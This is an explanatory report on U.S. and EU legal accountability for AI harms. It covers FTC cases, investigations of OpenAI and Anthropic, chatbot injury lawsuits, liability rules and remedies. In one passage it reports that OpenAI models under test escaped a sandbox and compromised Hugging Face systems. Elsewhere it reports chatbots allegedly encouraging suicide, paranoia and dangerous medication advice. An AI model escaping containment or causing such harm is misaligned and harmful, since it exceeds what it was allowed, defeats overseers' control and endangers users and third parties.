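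| System logs | The version in use, its instructions and permissions, and its actions | The lost database connection, and an instruction to answer anyway |
| Staff messages and customer complaints | When the company learned of the problem and what it did | An engineer's warning that the advertisement was no longer true |

Records made at the time of the events are usually more persuasive than later explanations. According to Antitrust magazine, FTC staff are more likely to believe ordinary business documents than what a company tells them in a meeting, and more likely to accept facts from an executive than from an outside lawyer.

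The staff can then close the investigation, negotiate a settlement or recommend a case. The commissioners can issue a complaint only if they have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law and consider the case in the public interest. If the company settles, the FTC publishes the proposed consent order for 30 days of public comment before deciding whether to make it final. Each later violation of a final order can cost the company up to $53,088. If the company refuses to settle, the FTC can bring the case before its own administrative judge or, in some circumstances, sue in federal court.

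### Rite Aid and Cox Media Group

The best-known unfairness case about AI involved Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from October 2012 to July 2020 to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse* (2023) reports the FTC's allegations that the chain built its database from low-quality images, often from security cameras, and did not tell customers about the system. *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* (Zahn, 2023) reports thousands of alleged false matches. Employees acted on these matches by following customers, searching them or calling the police.

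The FTC could bring its case against Rite Aid without a false advertisement because being searched or publicly accused is an injury, and customers could not avoid a system they had not heard of. Facial recognition may have reduced theft, but the FTC charged Rite Aid with using it without reasonable safeguards, and leaving those out did little to benefit customers. Rite Aid settled in December 2023 and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years* reports that the company disagreed with the allegations. No court ruled on whether they were true.

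The FTC accused Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms of deception in selling small businesses a service called Active Listening, which supposedly used AI to detect relevant conversations near people's smart devices and aim local advertisements at them. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large mark-up. It also alleged that the firms falsely claimed consumers had opted in, when they had at most accepted an app's compulsory terms. In the FTC's view, the service would have been illegal even if it had worked, because accepting such terms is not consent to recording inside the home.

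Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, a total of $930,000 for Cox's customers. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that the orders became final on 27 August 2026 by a 2–0 vote. The FTC had also charged the two smaller firms with giving Cox the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, because they supplied misleading sales material. A much more contentious case against Rytr centred on the same theory.

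### The dispute over Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant, and one of its 43 functions used to write customer reviews. *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, the FTC's 2024 complaint, gives the example of a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The software produced a review in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog now smelled better and shed less hair. Subscribers paying $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews. Twenty-four of them generated more than 10,000 each, and one generated over 83,000 for packing and moving companies.

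The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive others, though not that Rytr had lied to anyone itself. It also alleged that offering the review generator was unfair. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering any service for generating reviews. Three of the five commissioners approved the order in December 2024.

They mainly argued that the software invented details the user had not supplied, so a user who posted the review would almost certainly be publishing something false. In replies to critics, the FTC (2024) stressed the huge number of reviews and denied that every company offering such a tool would be breaking the law. Consumer Reports (2024) supported the case, arguing that fake reviews persist because those responsible, including platforms that make them easier to produce, face few consequences. Three other consumer groups wanted Rytr to block requests that were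 clearly for reviews in bulk, but the FTC considered the ban sufficient.

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, replied that under the same theory, the makers of pencils and printers would be liable too. An honest customer could use the tool for a first draft and correct it, and the FTC had not identified any published review that came from Rytr. Ferguson compared the case to the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that Sony's video recorders were lawful, even though some people used them for illegal copying, because they also had substantial legal uses. On this view, the supplier of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the tool to deceive people.

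Ferguson became chairman in 2025, and the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr that December. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two main reasons. The first is that the original complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any deception, or show a likely injury that outweighed the tool's benefits. The second is that the original order burdened AI innovation, which the White House had told the agency not to do.

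The usage figures are the best evidence for the original case. Rytr's own records showed 83,000 reviews of movers, more than any one customer could honestly write. But the FTC could have searched review sites for text from those records, and without a match it had to infer that the reviews had reached consumers. That inference is strong for the heaviest users but weak for someone who generated three reviews. A cap on each account would have restricted the heaviest users without taking the tool away from light users. No court ruled on either side's theory, so the case set no judicial precedent on when an AI company is responsible for its users' deception.

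Ferguson's test makes a developer's misuse alerts, account reviews and staff messages important evidence of what it knew. A test based only on actual knowledge would reward companies for not looking for misuse. The words "reason to know" reduce that incentive, because a company that ignores obvious signs can still be liable.

### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of possible security incidents. On 30 September an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies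 over potential safety risks. The investigation began before OpenAI's July disclosure, so news of the Hugging Face incident cannot have prompted it, but that incident and later ones added to the pressure on the companies.

On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed the demands and said they were meant to gather information about potential consumer protection violations, but declined to comment further. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed person who said each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy documents. The same person expected the FTC to question senior executives and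 to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

The evaluator METR may be one of those organisations. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that an FTC official confirmed the investigation, and describes METR as one of its subjects. But the October demands that the agency confirmed went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC Act mainly covers organisations that operate for profit, so METR seems likely to be more useful as a witness than as a defendant. It has seen internal evidence from both companies that the public has not. If evaluators expect the government to demand their files, however, companies may become more reluctant to give them access.

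A civil investigative demand is a request for evidence, not a charge. To bring a deception case, the FTC would need to find a statement about safety or privacy that was likely to mislead customers, which would explain why it asked for marketing materials. A company that advertised strict controls on its models while its staff were reporting escapes would be vulnerable to such a case. General statements about taking safety seriously would be much harder to challenge.

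An unfairness case would require an injury to consumers, but not such a statement. Hugging Face and its users could hardly have protected themselves from another company's test, but the FTC would have to show what harm they suffered. Many of the other incidents may have harmed nobody. OpenAI could also argue that testing dangerous abilities before release benefits the public. The FTC could answer, as in the pharmacy example, that it is challenging testing without adequate isolation.

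### Responsibility for AI agents

On 25 September, FTC Chairman Ferguson said at a Reuters event that companies describe AI agents in human terms to avoid liability for what the agents do. Ferguson argued that when a tool follows someone's instruction, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson also opposed new laws for now, preferring to enforce existing ones, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

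These remarks fit the Rytr dissent better than they might seem to. Rytr could blame its customers, who decided what to do with the reviews, but OpenAI was itself running the models that broke into Hugging Face, so it has no independent user to blame. The comparison with an ordinary tool is less helpful, though, when an agent does something nobody told it to do. The FTC would then have to examine whether the company gave the agent more access than it needed or ignored earlier signs of trouble.

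Section 5 has an advantage over criminal law here because the FTC does not have to prove intent. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate that hacking laws, which require a person to access a computer intentionally, are poorly suited to autonomous agents.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". A chairman's remarks are not binding, so Zweifel-Keegan overstates their effect in concluding that companies now face a de facto federal standard requiring unalterable logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. But a company without such logs would struggle to show that its agent had gone beyond reasonable limits despite proper controls.

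### The proposed statement on state AI laws

In July 2026 the FTC proposed the policy statement on state AI laws that President Trump had ordered. It concerns companies that alter AI outputs to comply with such laws. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that, in the FTC's view, users expect accuracy because AI companies have long presented their products as giving the most reliable answers possible. A company that steers answers away from accuracy without telling users may therefore be deceiving them. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), this is true even if the company was trying to comply with a state law. The company may be able to avoid the problem by clearly disclosing what its model aims to do.

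The proposal names Colorado's AI law as an example. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) added that federal regulation overrides such a law where the two conflict.

Part of this is ordinary deception law. If a software company advertises that its hiring tool picks the most suitable applicants, then secretly makes it less accurate to satisfy a state, employers do not get what they paid for. The dispute is over how much a company promises when it markets a chatbot as helpful, and who decides which answers are accurate. Many political and moral questions have no official reference like the one for medicines. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government would become the arbiter of truth.

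Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that the constitutional right to free speech protects a developer's choices about what its model produces. It cites the FTC's 2004 refusal to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced". The chairman at the time reasoned that the agency would have had to judge the news coverage itself. The comparison is stronger for answers about politics than for a tool that scores loan applicants, where accuracy is easier to measure.

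The claim that federal law overrides the state laws is also doubtful. If a company can avoid deception by disclosing the changes it makes to obey a state law, it can comply with both state and federal law. Colorado is also an odd example, because an employer could meet the notice, record-keeping and review duties in the state's replacement law without changing any scores.

The public comment period ended on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final policy statement by early December. Even a final one would have limited legal force. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, though companies may still change their products to avoid an investigation.

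### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can bring consumer protection cases under state law without waiting for the FTC. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence. On 28 September 2026 the state asked for a temporary injunction. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the injunction would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party.

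Florida's two requests need different evidence. A ban on offering ChatGPT to minors concerns a product already in use, so the state can rely on ChatGPT's conversations with teenagers and what happened afterwards. A limit on development would affect models the public has never used, and a lawsuit over past harm would then work partly like a requirement for advance approval. Walker reports that Florida cited the newly reported security incidents in its request. Those incidents could support the limit on development, but they are weak evidence about whether ChatGPT leads teenagers to violence.

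On 14 October, the same day as the FTC's demands, a group of state attorneys general filed a separate suit. According to Curi, they allege that OpenAI misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. This claim may be easier to prove than Florida's accusation about crime and violence, because the states can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records. They do not have to prove that a conversation caused a particular crime. Causation is also difficult to prove when injured people sue.

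### Consumer authorities in the EU and the UK

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar test for deception. It forbids claims and omissions that mislead the average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made, and national authorities enforce it. In June 2025 Italy's authority opened an investigation into whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The directive applies to any company that sells to consumers, so an authority can act on a misleading chatbot advertisement even if the AI Act does not class the product as high-risk.

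Until April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had to ask a court to enforce most consumer law. It can now decide for itself that a company broke the law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The FTC, by contrast, generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5.

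## Suing for injury caused by an AI system

An order against the pharmacy chain might stop its chatbot from giving dangerous advice, but the customer who ended up in hospital would usually have to sue for compensation. American injury law is mostly state law, so the details vary. The two main claims are negligence, which requires proof that the company was careless, and strict product liability, which requires proof that a product was defective but not that anyone was careless.

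### What the injured person must prove

| Element | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The defendant owed the victim a duty of care | The defendant made or sold a product |
| Wrong | The defendant took less than reasonable care (breach) | The product was defective when the defendant supplied it |
| Causation | The carelessness caused the injury | The defect caused the injury |
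| Damage | The victim suffered a harm that the law compensates | The same |

A company generally owes a duty of care to people its conduct could foreseeably injure. It usually has no duty to protect people from themselves or from each other, unless it has a special relationship with one of them, as a hospital has with its patients.

Courts often decide whether a company breached its duty by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an injury without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the pharmacy chain could have reconnected its drug database for $20,000, and running the chatbot without it created a 5% chance of a $5 million injury. The expected loss was $250,000, so leaving the database disconnected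 was careless. In many states, breaking a safety statute also counts as a breach, a rule called negligence per se.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the carelessness or defect, and that the connection is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Suppose the chatbot gives 12 dangerous answers to 2,000 questions without the database and three with it. If the database never introduces new errors, the chance that it would have prevented a given dangerous answer is 1 − 3/12, or 75%. That meets the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not". If the database only cut the number to eight, the chance would be 33%. A customer with no other evidence would then lose, even though the missing database caused a third of the dangerous answers. Replaying the customer's conversation with the database connected could provide that evidence.

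Compensation can cover medical bills, lost earnings and pain, and a family can claim for a relative's death. Courts are more reluctant to compensate emotional harm without a physical injury, and they generally leave purely financial losses to contract law.

### Design defects and missing warnings

A design defect affects every copy of a product. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh its risks against its benefits and usually require the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. California allows either test, and under the second the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that victims do not have to prove an alternative design, though evidence of one can still help persuade a jury.

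The obvious alternative for the pharmacy's chatbot is to have it refuse questions about combining medicines whenever the database is unavailable. An expert could run both versions on the same questions and report how many dangerous answers the change prevents, how many useful answers it blocks and what it costs. A jury could not make that comparison if the proposal were only to "make the chatbot safer".

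A feature that the company added later can help show that an alternative was practical. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes a feature OpenAI introduced in May 2026 that lets adult users choose someone the company may notify if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. Federal courts do not admit a later improvement as proof of a defect, because that would discourage repairs, but they may admit it if the company disputes that the improvement was feasible. California state courts admit such evidence more readily in strict liability cases.

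A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning about a danger the company knew or should have known about. The victim must show that a proper warning would have changed what happened. The pharmacy chatbot's general warning about mistakes is probably inadequate, but a customer who never reads warnings may still lose the case. A warning does not excuse a dangerous design that the company could easily have fixed.

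### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the app was not a product and that its output was protected speech.

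In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims where they arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about both, but Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. These included the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms such as stuttering.

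The line between design and expression will be hard to apply. A missing age check is plainly a design choice, but a character's insistence that it is human consists of words, even though it results from a design choice. The precedents were also weak. Judge Conway relied partly on a Florida trial court's decision that Lyft's app was a product, and partly on a recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr, which ended before any judge had adopted the recommendation.

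On negligence, the judge found that Garcia had plausibly alleged a duty of care, on the grounds that the companies created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. She found no special relationship, because the companies did not have custody of Sewell. She also allowed the claim about missing warnings to proceed, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers.

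Google had neither made nor distributed the app, but a component supplier can be liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier takes a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's specialised computing services. Judge Conway found these allegations sufficient, though she noted that it would not have been enough for the app to use similar technology that Google had published. She also let Garcia argue that Google knowingly helped Character Technologies, because researchers at Google had warned about the dangers of its earlier chatbot model. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* quotes Google's reply that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component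 of it.

As in the Workday case, the judge had to take the claimant's allegations as true, so the ruling established only that Garcia's case could proceed. It does not bind other courts. Rinkerman notes that the court refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, as did those in several related cases. No jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death or whether Google was also responsible, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

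### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains claims in strict liability and negligence, each based on defective design and failure to warn. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but that no safeguard ended the conversations.

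In February 2026 a California judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others so that one judge could manage them. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) paused the cases until the state assigned that judge, and in the meantime barred further arguments about whether the claims were legally valid. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Grouping cases avoids contradictory rulings and repeated searches of the same records, but it can delay families who were close to a decision.

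Five of the eight cases in the original request concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The people who died were aged 16 to 48. Other claimants say ChatGPT reinforced their delusions. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the claimants, announced three more suits, including one over the suicide of a 15-year-old. It expects these suits to join the group.

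A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his paranoia. His mother's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his own estate sued in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to dismiss or pause the federal case, because the state case would not resolve all the claims. The two courts could therefore decide similar questions differently.

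Two other suits closely resemble the pharmacy case. The parents of a 19-year-old student allege that ChatGPT recommended a fatal drug combination, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that the chatbot gave a woman a schedule for reducing her seizure medicine. These cases may allow a clearer test of causation than suicide cases, because a doctor can compare the advice with medical guidance and a toxicologist can say what the drugs did.

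In the Florida State University case, the victims never used the product. A gunman killed two people at the university in April 2025 and wounded six. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused man on a location, a time of day and a weapon, according to Fortune (2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, and the company denied wrongdoing. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second suit in August. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case.

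No court appears to have decided by early December 2026 whether ChatGPT is defective or whether it caused any of these injuries.

### The companies' defences

AI companies can argue that strict product liability doesn't cover chatbots because it applies only to products and a chatbot is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says courts have typically treated software as a service. In a case brought by a father in California, Google argues that a chatbot's output changes too much for product liability to fit. Victims answer that they are challenging features the company chose for all users. Courts are becoming more receptive to that argument, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes American courts as increasingly looking at what software does and how it was designed. If the companies' defence succeeds, victims can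 still claim negligence, which does not require a product.

**The output is protected speech.** American courts have long hesitated to hold publishers liable for what readers do with a book. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to two readers who relied on it and needed liver transplants. But the court distinguished the guide from aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot is closer to a chart than to a book when it checks drug combinations, but not when it discusses the meaning of life.

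Judge Conway allowed Character Technologies to argue that its users had a right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She was unsure whether words produced by a language model express any person's choice. Even protected speech can create liability in extreme cases. In 1997 an appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, though the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has argued that free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

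**Federal law protects online platforms.** Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) expects OpenAI to raise this defence in the California cases. The defence seems weak because ChatGPT composes its answers instead of hosting other people's posts. Section 230 does not protect a service that helped create the harmful content, even if the user's prompt and the training data came from others, as a company could argue. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) also considers Section 230 unlikely to block claims about design. The Garcia ruling did not address Section 230.

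An AI company may argue that the user caused the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide or a crime as an independent act that broke the chain of causation, but many now ask whether the act was a foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct. In the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that Adam had misused ChatGPT and bypassed its safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines can use the records of those exchanges to argue that the company had ample notice of the danger. Both arguments could be partly right, and a jury can often reduce damages for the user's share of the fault.

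A recent verdict about social media suggests that juries will accept claims of this kind. According to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, a Los Angeles judge upheld a finding that Meta and Google had harmed the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Her case did not involve a suicide or a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how an appeals court would rule in a case involving either.

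OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the Florida gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi says the company should have built ChatGPT to alert someone who could tell the police, according to PBS. In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. A therapist knows the patient, but a chatbot company would have to find a few future killers among a vast number of people who ask about guns, and most of its alerts would be false. Joshi's argument that ChatGPT should have refused to help with certain questions is stronger, because refusing does not require the company to identify anyone.

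The duty is easier to establish once a company knows who is in danger. In April 2026 a woman told a California court that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing (*ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

### Why a company may skip a worthwhile safeguard

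These defences affect safety as well as compensation, because they make a company less likely to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would prevent two injuries of $5 million each. It would avoid $10 million of harm, so it is well worth buying, and a court would find a company careless for leaving it out.

If every victim recovered full damages, the company would owe $10 million and would buy the $2 million safeguard. If only one victim in ten recovers damages, the company expects to owe $1 million. It saves $1 million by not buying the safeguard, and the victims bear the other $9 million of harm. The company would buy the safeguard only if more than one victim in five recovered damages.

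Settlements for less than the full loss raise the break-even point. If compensated victims receive half their losses on average, two in five victims must be compensated before the safeguard pays for itself. Legal fees and bad publicity lower the break-even point. A company that expects the injuries to cost it $1.5 million in lost sales and legal fees, whoever wins, would buy the safeguard even if only slightly more than one victim in 20 received compensation.

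Courts could correct the incentive by making the company pay more in the cases it loses. If one victim in ten recovers, damages of ten times the loss would make the company's expected payout equal the harm, and damages of more than twice the loss would make this safeguard worth buying. American courts can add punitive damages to compensation, but most states require proof of something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard for safety. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation. Helping more victims prove their claims would strengthen the incentive without running into either limit.

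### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) changes what victims must prove. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that lawyers disagreed about applying to software.

The new directive lists software as a product, and its introductory text includes AI systems and software used over the internet in that category. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. They cannot use the directive to claim for discrimination or purely financial loss.

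A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product may change as it learns. A company that controls a product after sale remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. If an update substantially changes an older product, the changed version counts as newly marketed, so an AI system first sold in November 2026 may later come under the directive.

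Victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive helps them in several ways:

- If a victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
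- The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the victim shows they are likely.

A company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the pharmacy case, the customer could present the conversation and the hospital record, and the court could order the chain to produce its logs and test results. If the chain refused, the court would presume a defect. The chain could still try to show that the customer had taken the medicines before asking.

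A company can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product, though countries may limit this defence. A court can reduce the award if the victim was careless, but not because a third party's crime contributed to the injury. The chain might argue that its chatbot supplied only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The argument is weaker for a chatbot because the customer would be blaming the software that produced the answer, but no court has yet decided this under the new directive.

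Each EU country must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Delay matters to victims because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a country misses the deadline, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot contradict clear national rules.

### Why the EU withdrew the AI Liability Directive

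In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken certain duties, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The directive would have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability, such as the applicant whom the supermarket's hiring software rejected.

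The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the EU's governments and Parliament. Several governments and industry groups thought the proposal unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product liability rules, and the Commission had begun a wider effort to reduce regulation. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that dropping it would leave victims with legal uncertainty. Fault-based claims now depend on each country's rules about evidence and causation.

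### Dividing the bill between companies

Several companies may have contributed to the same injury. The pharmacy chain wrote its chatbot's instructions and let it run without the database, while the model's developer may have trained it to answer confidently when it lacked information. Suppose a jury sets the customer's loss at $5 million and assigns 60% of the blame to the chain, 30% to the developer and 10% to the customer. Under joint liability, the customer can collect $4.5 million from either company, which must recover the other company's share from it. If each company pays only its own share, the customer gets $3 million from the chain and must pursue the developer for the other $1.5 million.

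The EU directive uses joint liability, while the rules in American states vary. In negligence cases, California lets a victim collect all financial losses from any responsible defendant, but only that defendant's share of compensation for pain and suffering. Florida generally limits each defendant to its own share. Florida's rule could matter in the university shooting case because a jury might assign nearly all the blame to the gunman. However, Florida's Supreme Court held in 1997 that businesses accused of lax security could not reduce their share by blaming the gunman who shot a customer. Lawmakers have since changed this for property owners, but Joshi could argue that the 1997 rule still applies to other companies.

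Contracts between the companies can change who finally pays. A developer might promise to cover a deployer's losses (an indemnity), or cap its own liability at the fees the deployer paid. If the cap were $100,000, a chain that had paid the customer in full could recover only that amount of the developer's $1.5 million share. The cap does not limit what an injured person who didn't sign the contract can claim. American courts generally refuse to enforce terms that deny consumers compensation for injuries from defective products, and the EU directive forbids such terms.

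Many consumer contracts also require private arbitration and ban group claims. An arbitrator can award compensation, but the decision creates no precedent, and other victims may never hear of it. A bystander such as Joshi's husband accepted no terms and normally cannot be forced into arbitration. Children can often cancel contracts they made, as Garcia sought to do on her son's behalf. An adult who accepted ChatGPT's terms is less able to avoid arbitration, and state laws differ on whether the user's acceptance binds family members who sue over a death.

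### Insurance and losses too large to pay

Insurance helps victims collect, but it can remove a company's incentive to buy a safeguard. If the insurer charges the same premium with or without a $2 million safeguard, a fully insured company saves $2 million by leaving it out, even if every victim is compensated. The company has a reason to buy the safeguard if doing so lowers its premium by more than $2 million. To offer that discount, an insurer must be able to check that the safeguard works and estimate how many claims it prevents. Insurers have little data for this because there have been no verdicts against chatbot makers over deaths and most settlements are confidential.

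Some insurers have responded by withdrawing cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude injuries caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A small company with such an exclusion may be unable to pay even one large award, so the pharmacy chain should check its developer's insurance as well as the developer's promise to cover the chain's losses.

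No ordinary insurance policy would cover a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10 million. It would not spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though society would gain a net $80 million. If the law required $50 billion of insurance and the premium reflected the risk, the company would pay about $50 million a year without the safeguard, so it would have good reason to spend the $20 million.

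Few insurers could promise $50 billion alone. The American nuclear industry's shared scheme provides about $16 billion. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident at any plant exceeds that cover, all the operators must contribute. This gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. AI developers could form a similar pool, but reactor operators share a federal safety regulator and decades of accident records. Without these, a careful AI developer would want some way to inspect its rivals before agreeing to help pay for their accidents.

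## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

If the pharmacy chain's customer wins damages, the chain pays for one injury, but its chatbot can keep giving other people the same dangerous advice. To stop that, somebody has to change the product, restrict it or withdraw it. The right remedy depends on what causes the harm, whether the harm is still happening and who has the legal power to act.

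| Remedy | What it can fix | Who can order it | Usual speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Users' ignorance of a danger | Agencies, courts | Hours if the company agrees | Many people ignore it |
| Change to the product | The fault itself | Agencies through settlements, courts | Days if the company agrees, years if it fights | The change may fail or create a new fault |
| Suspension | Continuing harm while the cause is unknown | Courts, or an agency that issued a permit | Days with a permit, longer in court | Everyone loses the service |
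| Recall | A fault in products already in use | NHTSA for US cars, market surveillance authorities in the EU | Days for software that updates online | Only as good as the repair |
| Deletion of data or models | A company's gain from unlawful data | FTC through settlements, courts | Often years after the company took the data | Hard to verify |
| Refund | Customers' lost money | Courts, often at an agency's request | Months to years | The product stays the same |
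| Fine | The incentive to break the law | EU authorities, US courts | Years | Victims usually get nothing |
| Damages | A victim's loss | Courts | Years | Reaches only people who sue |
| Outside monitor | Doubt about whether the company obeys an order | Courts, or agencies through settlements | Begins after the order and lasts years | Depends on the monitor's access and independence |

Companies can usually act faster than anyone can force them to. The pharmacy chain could block questions about medicines within an hour and reconnect the drug database within a week, while a dispute over refunds could last years. A regulator can therefore ask for the quick measures first and use its slower powers only if needed.

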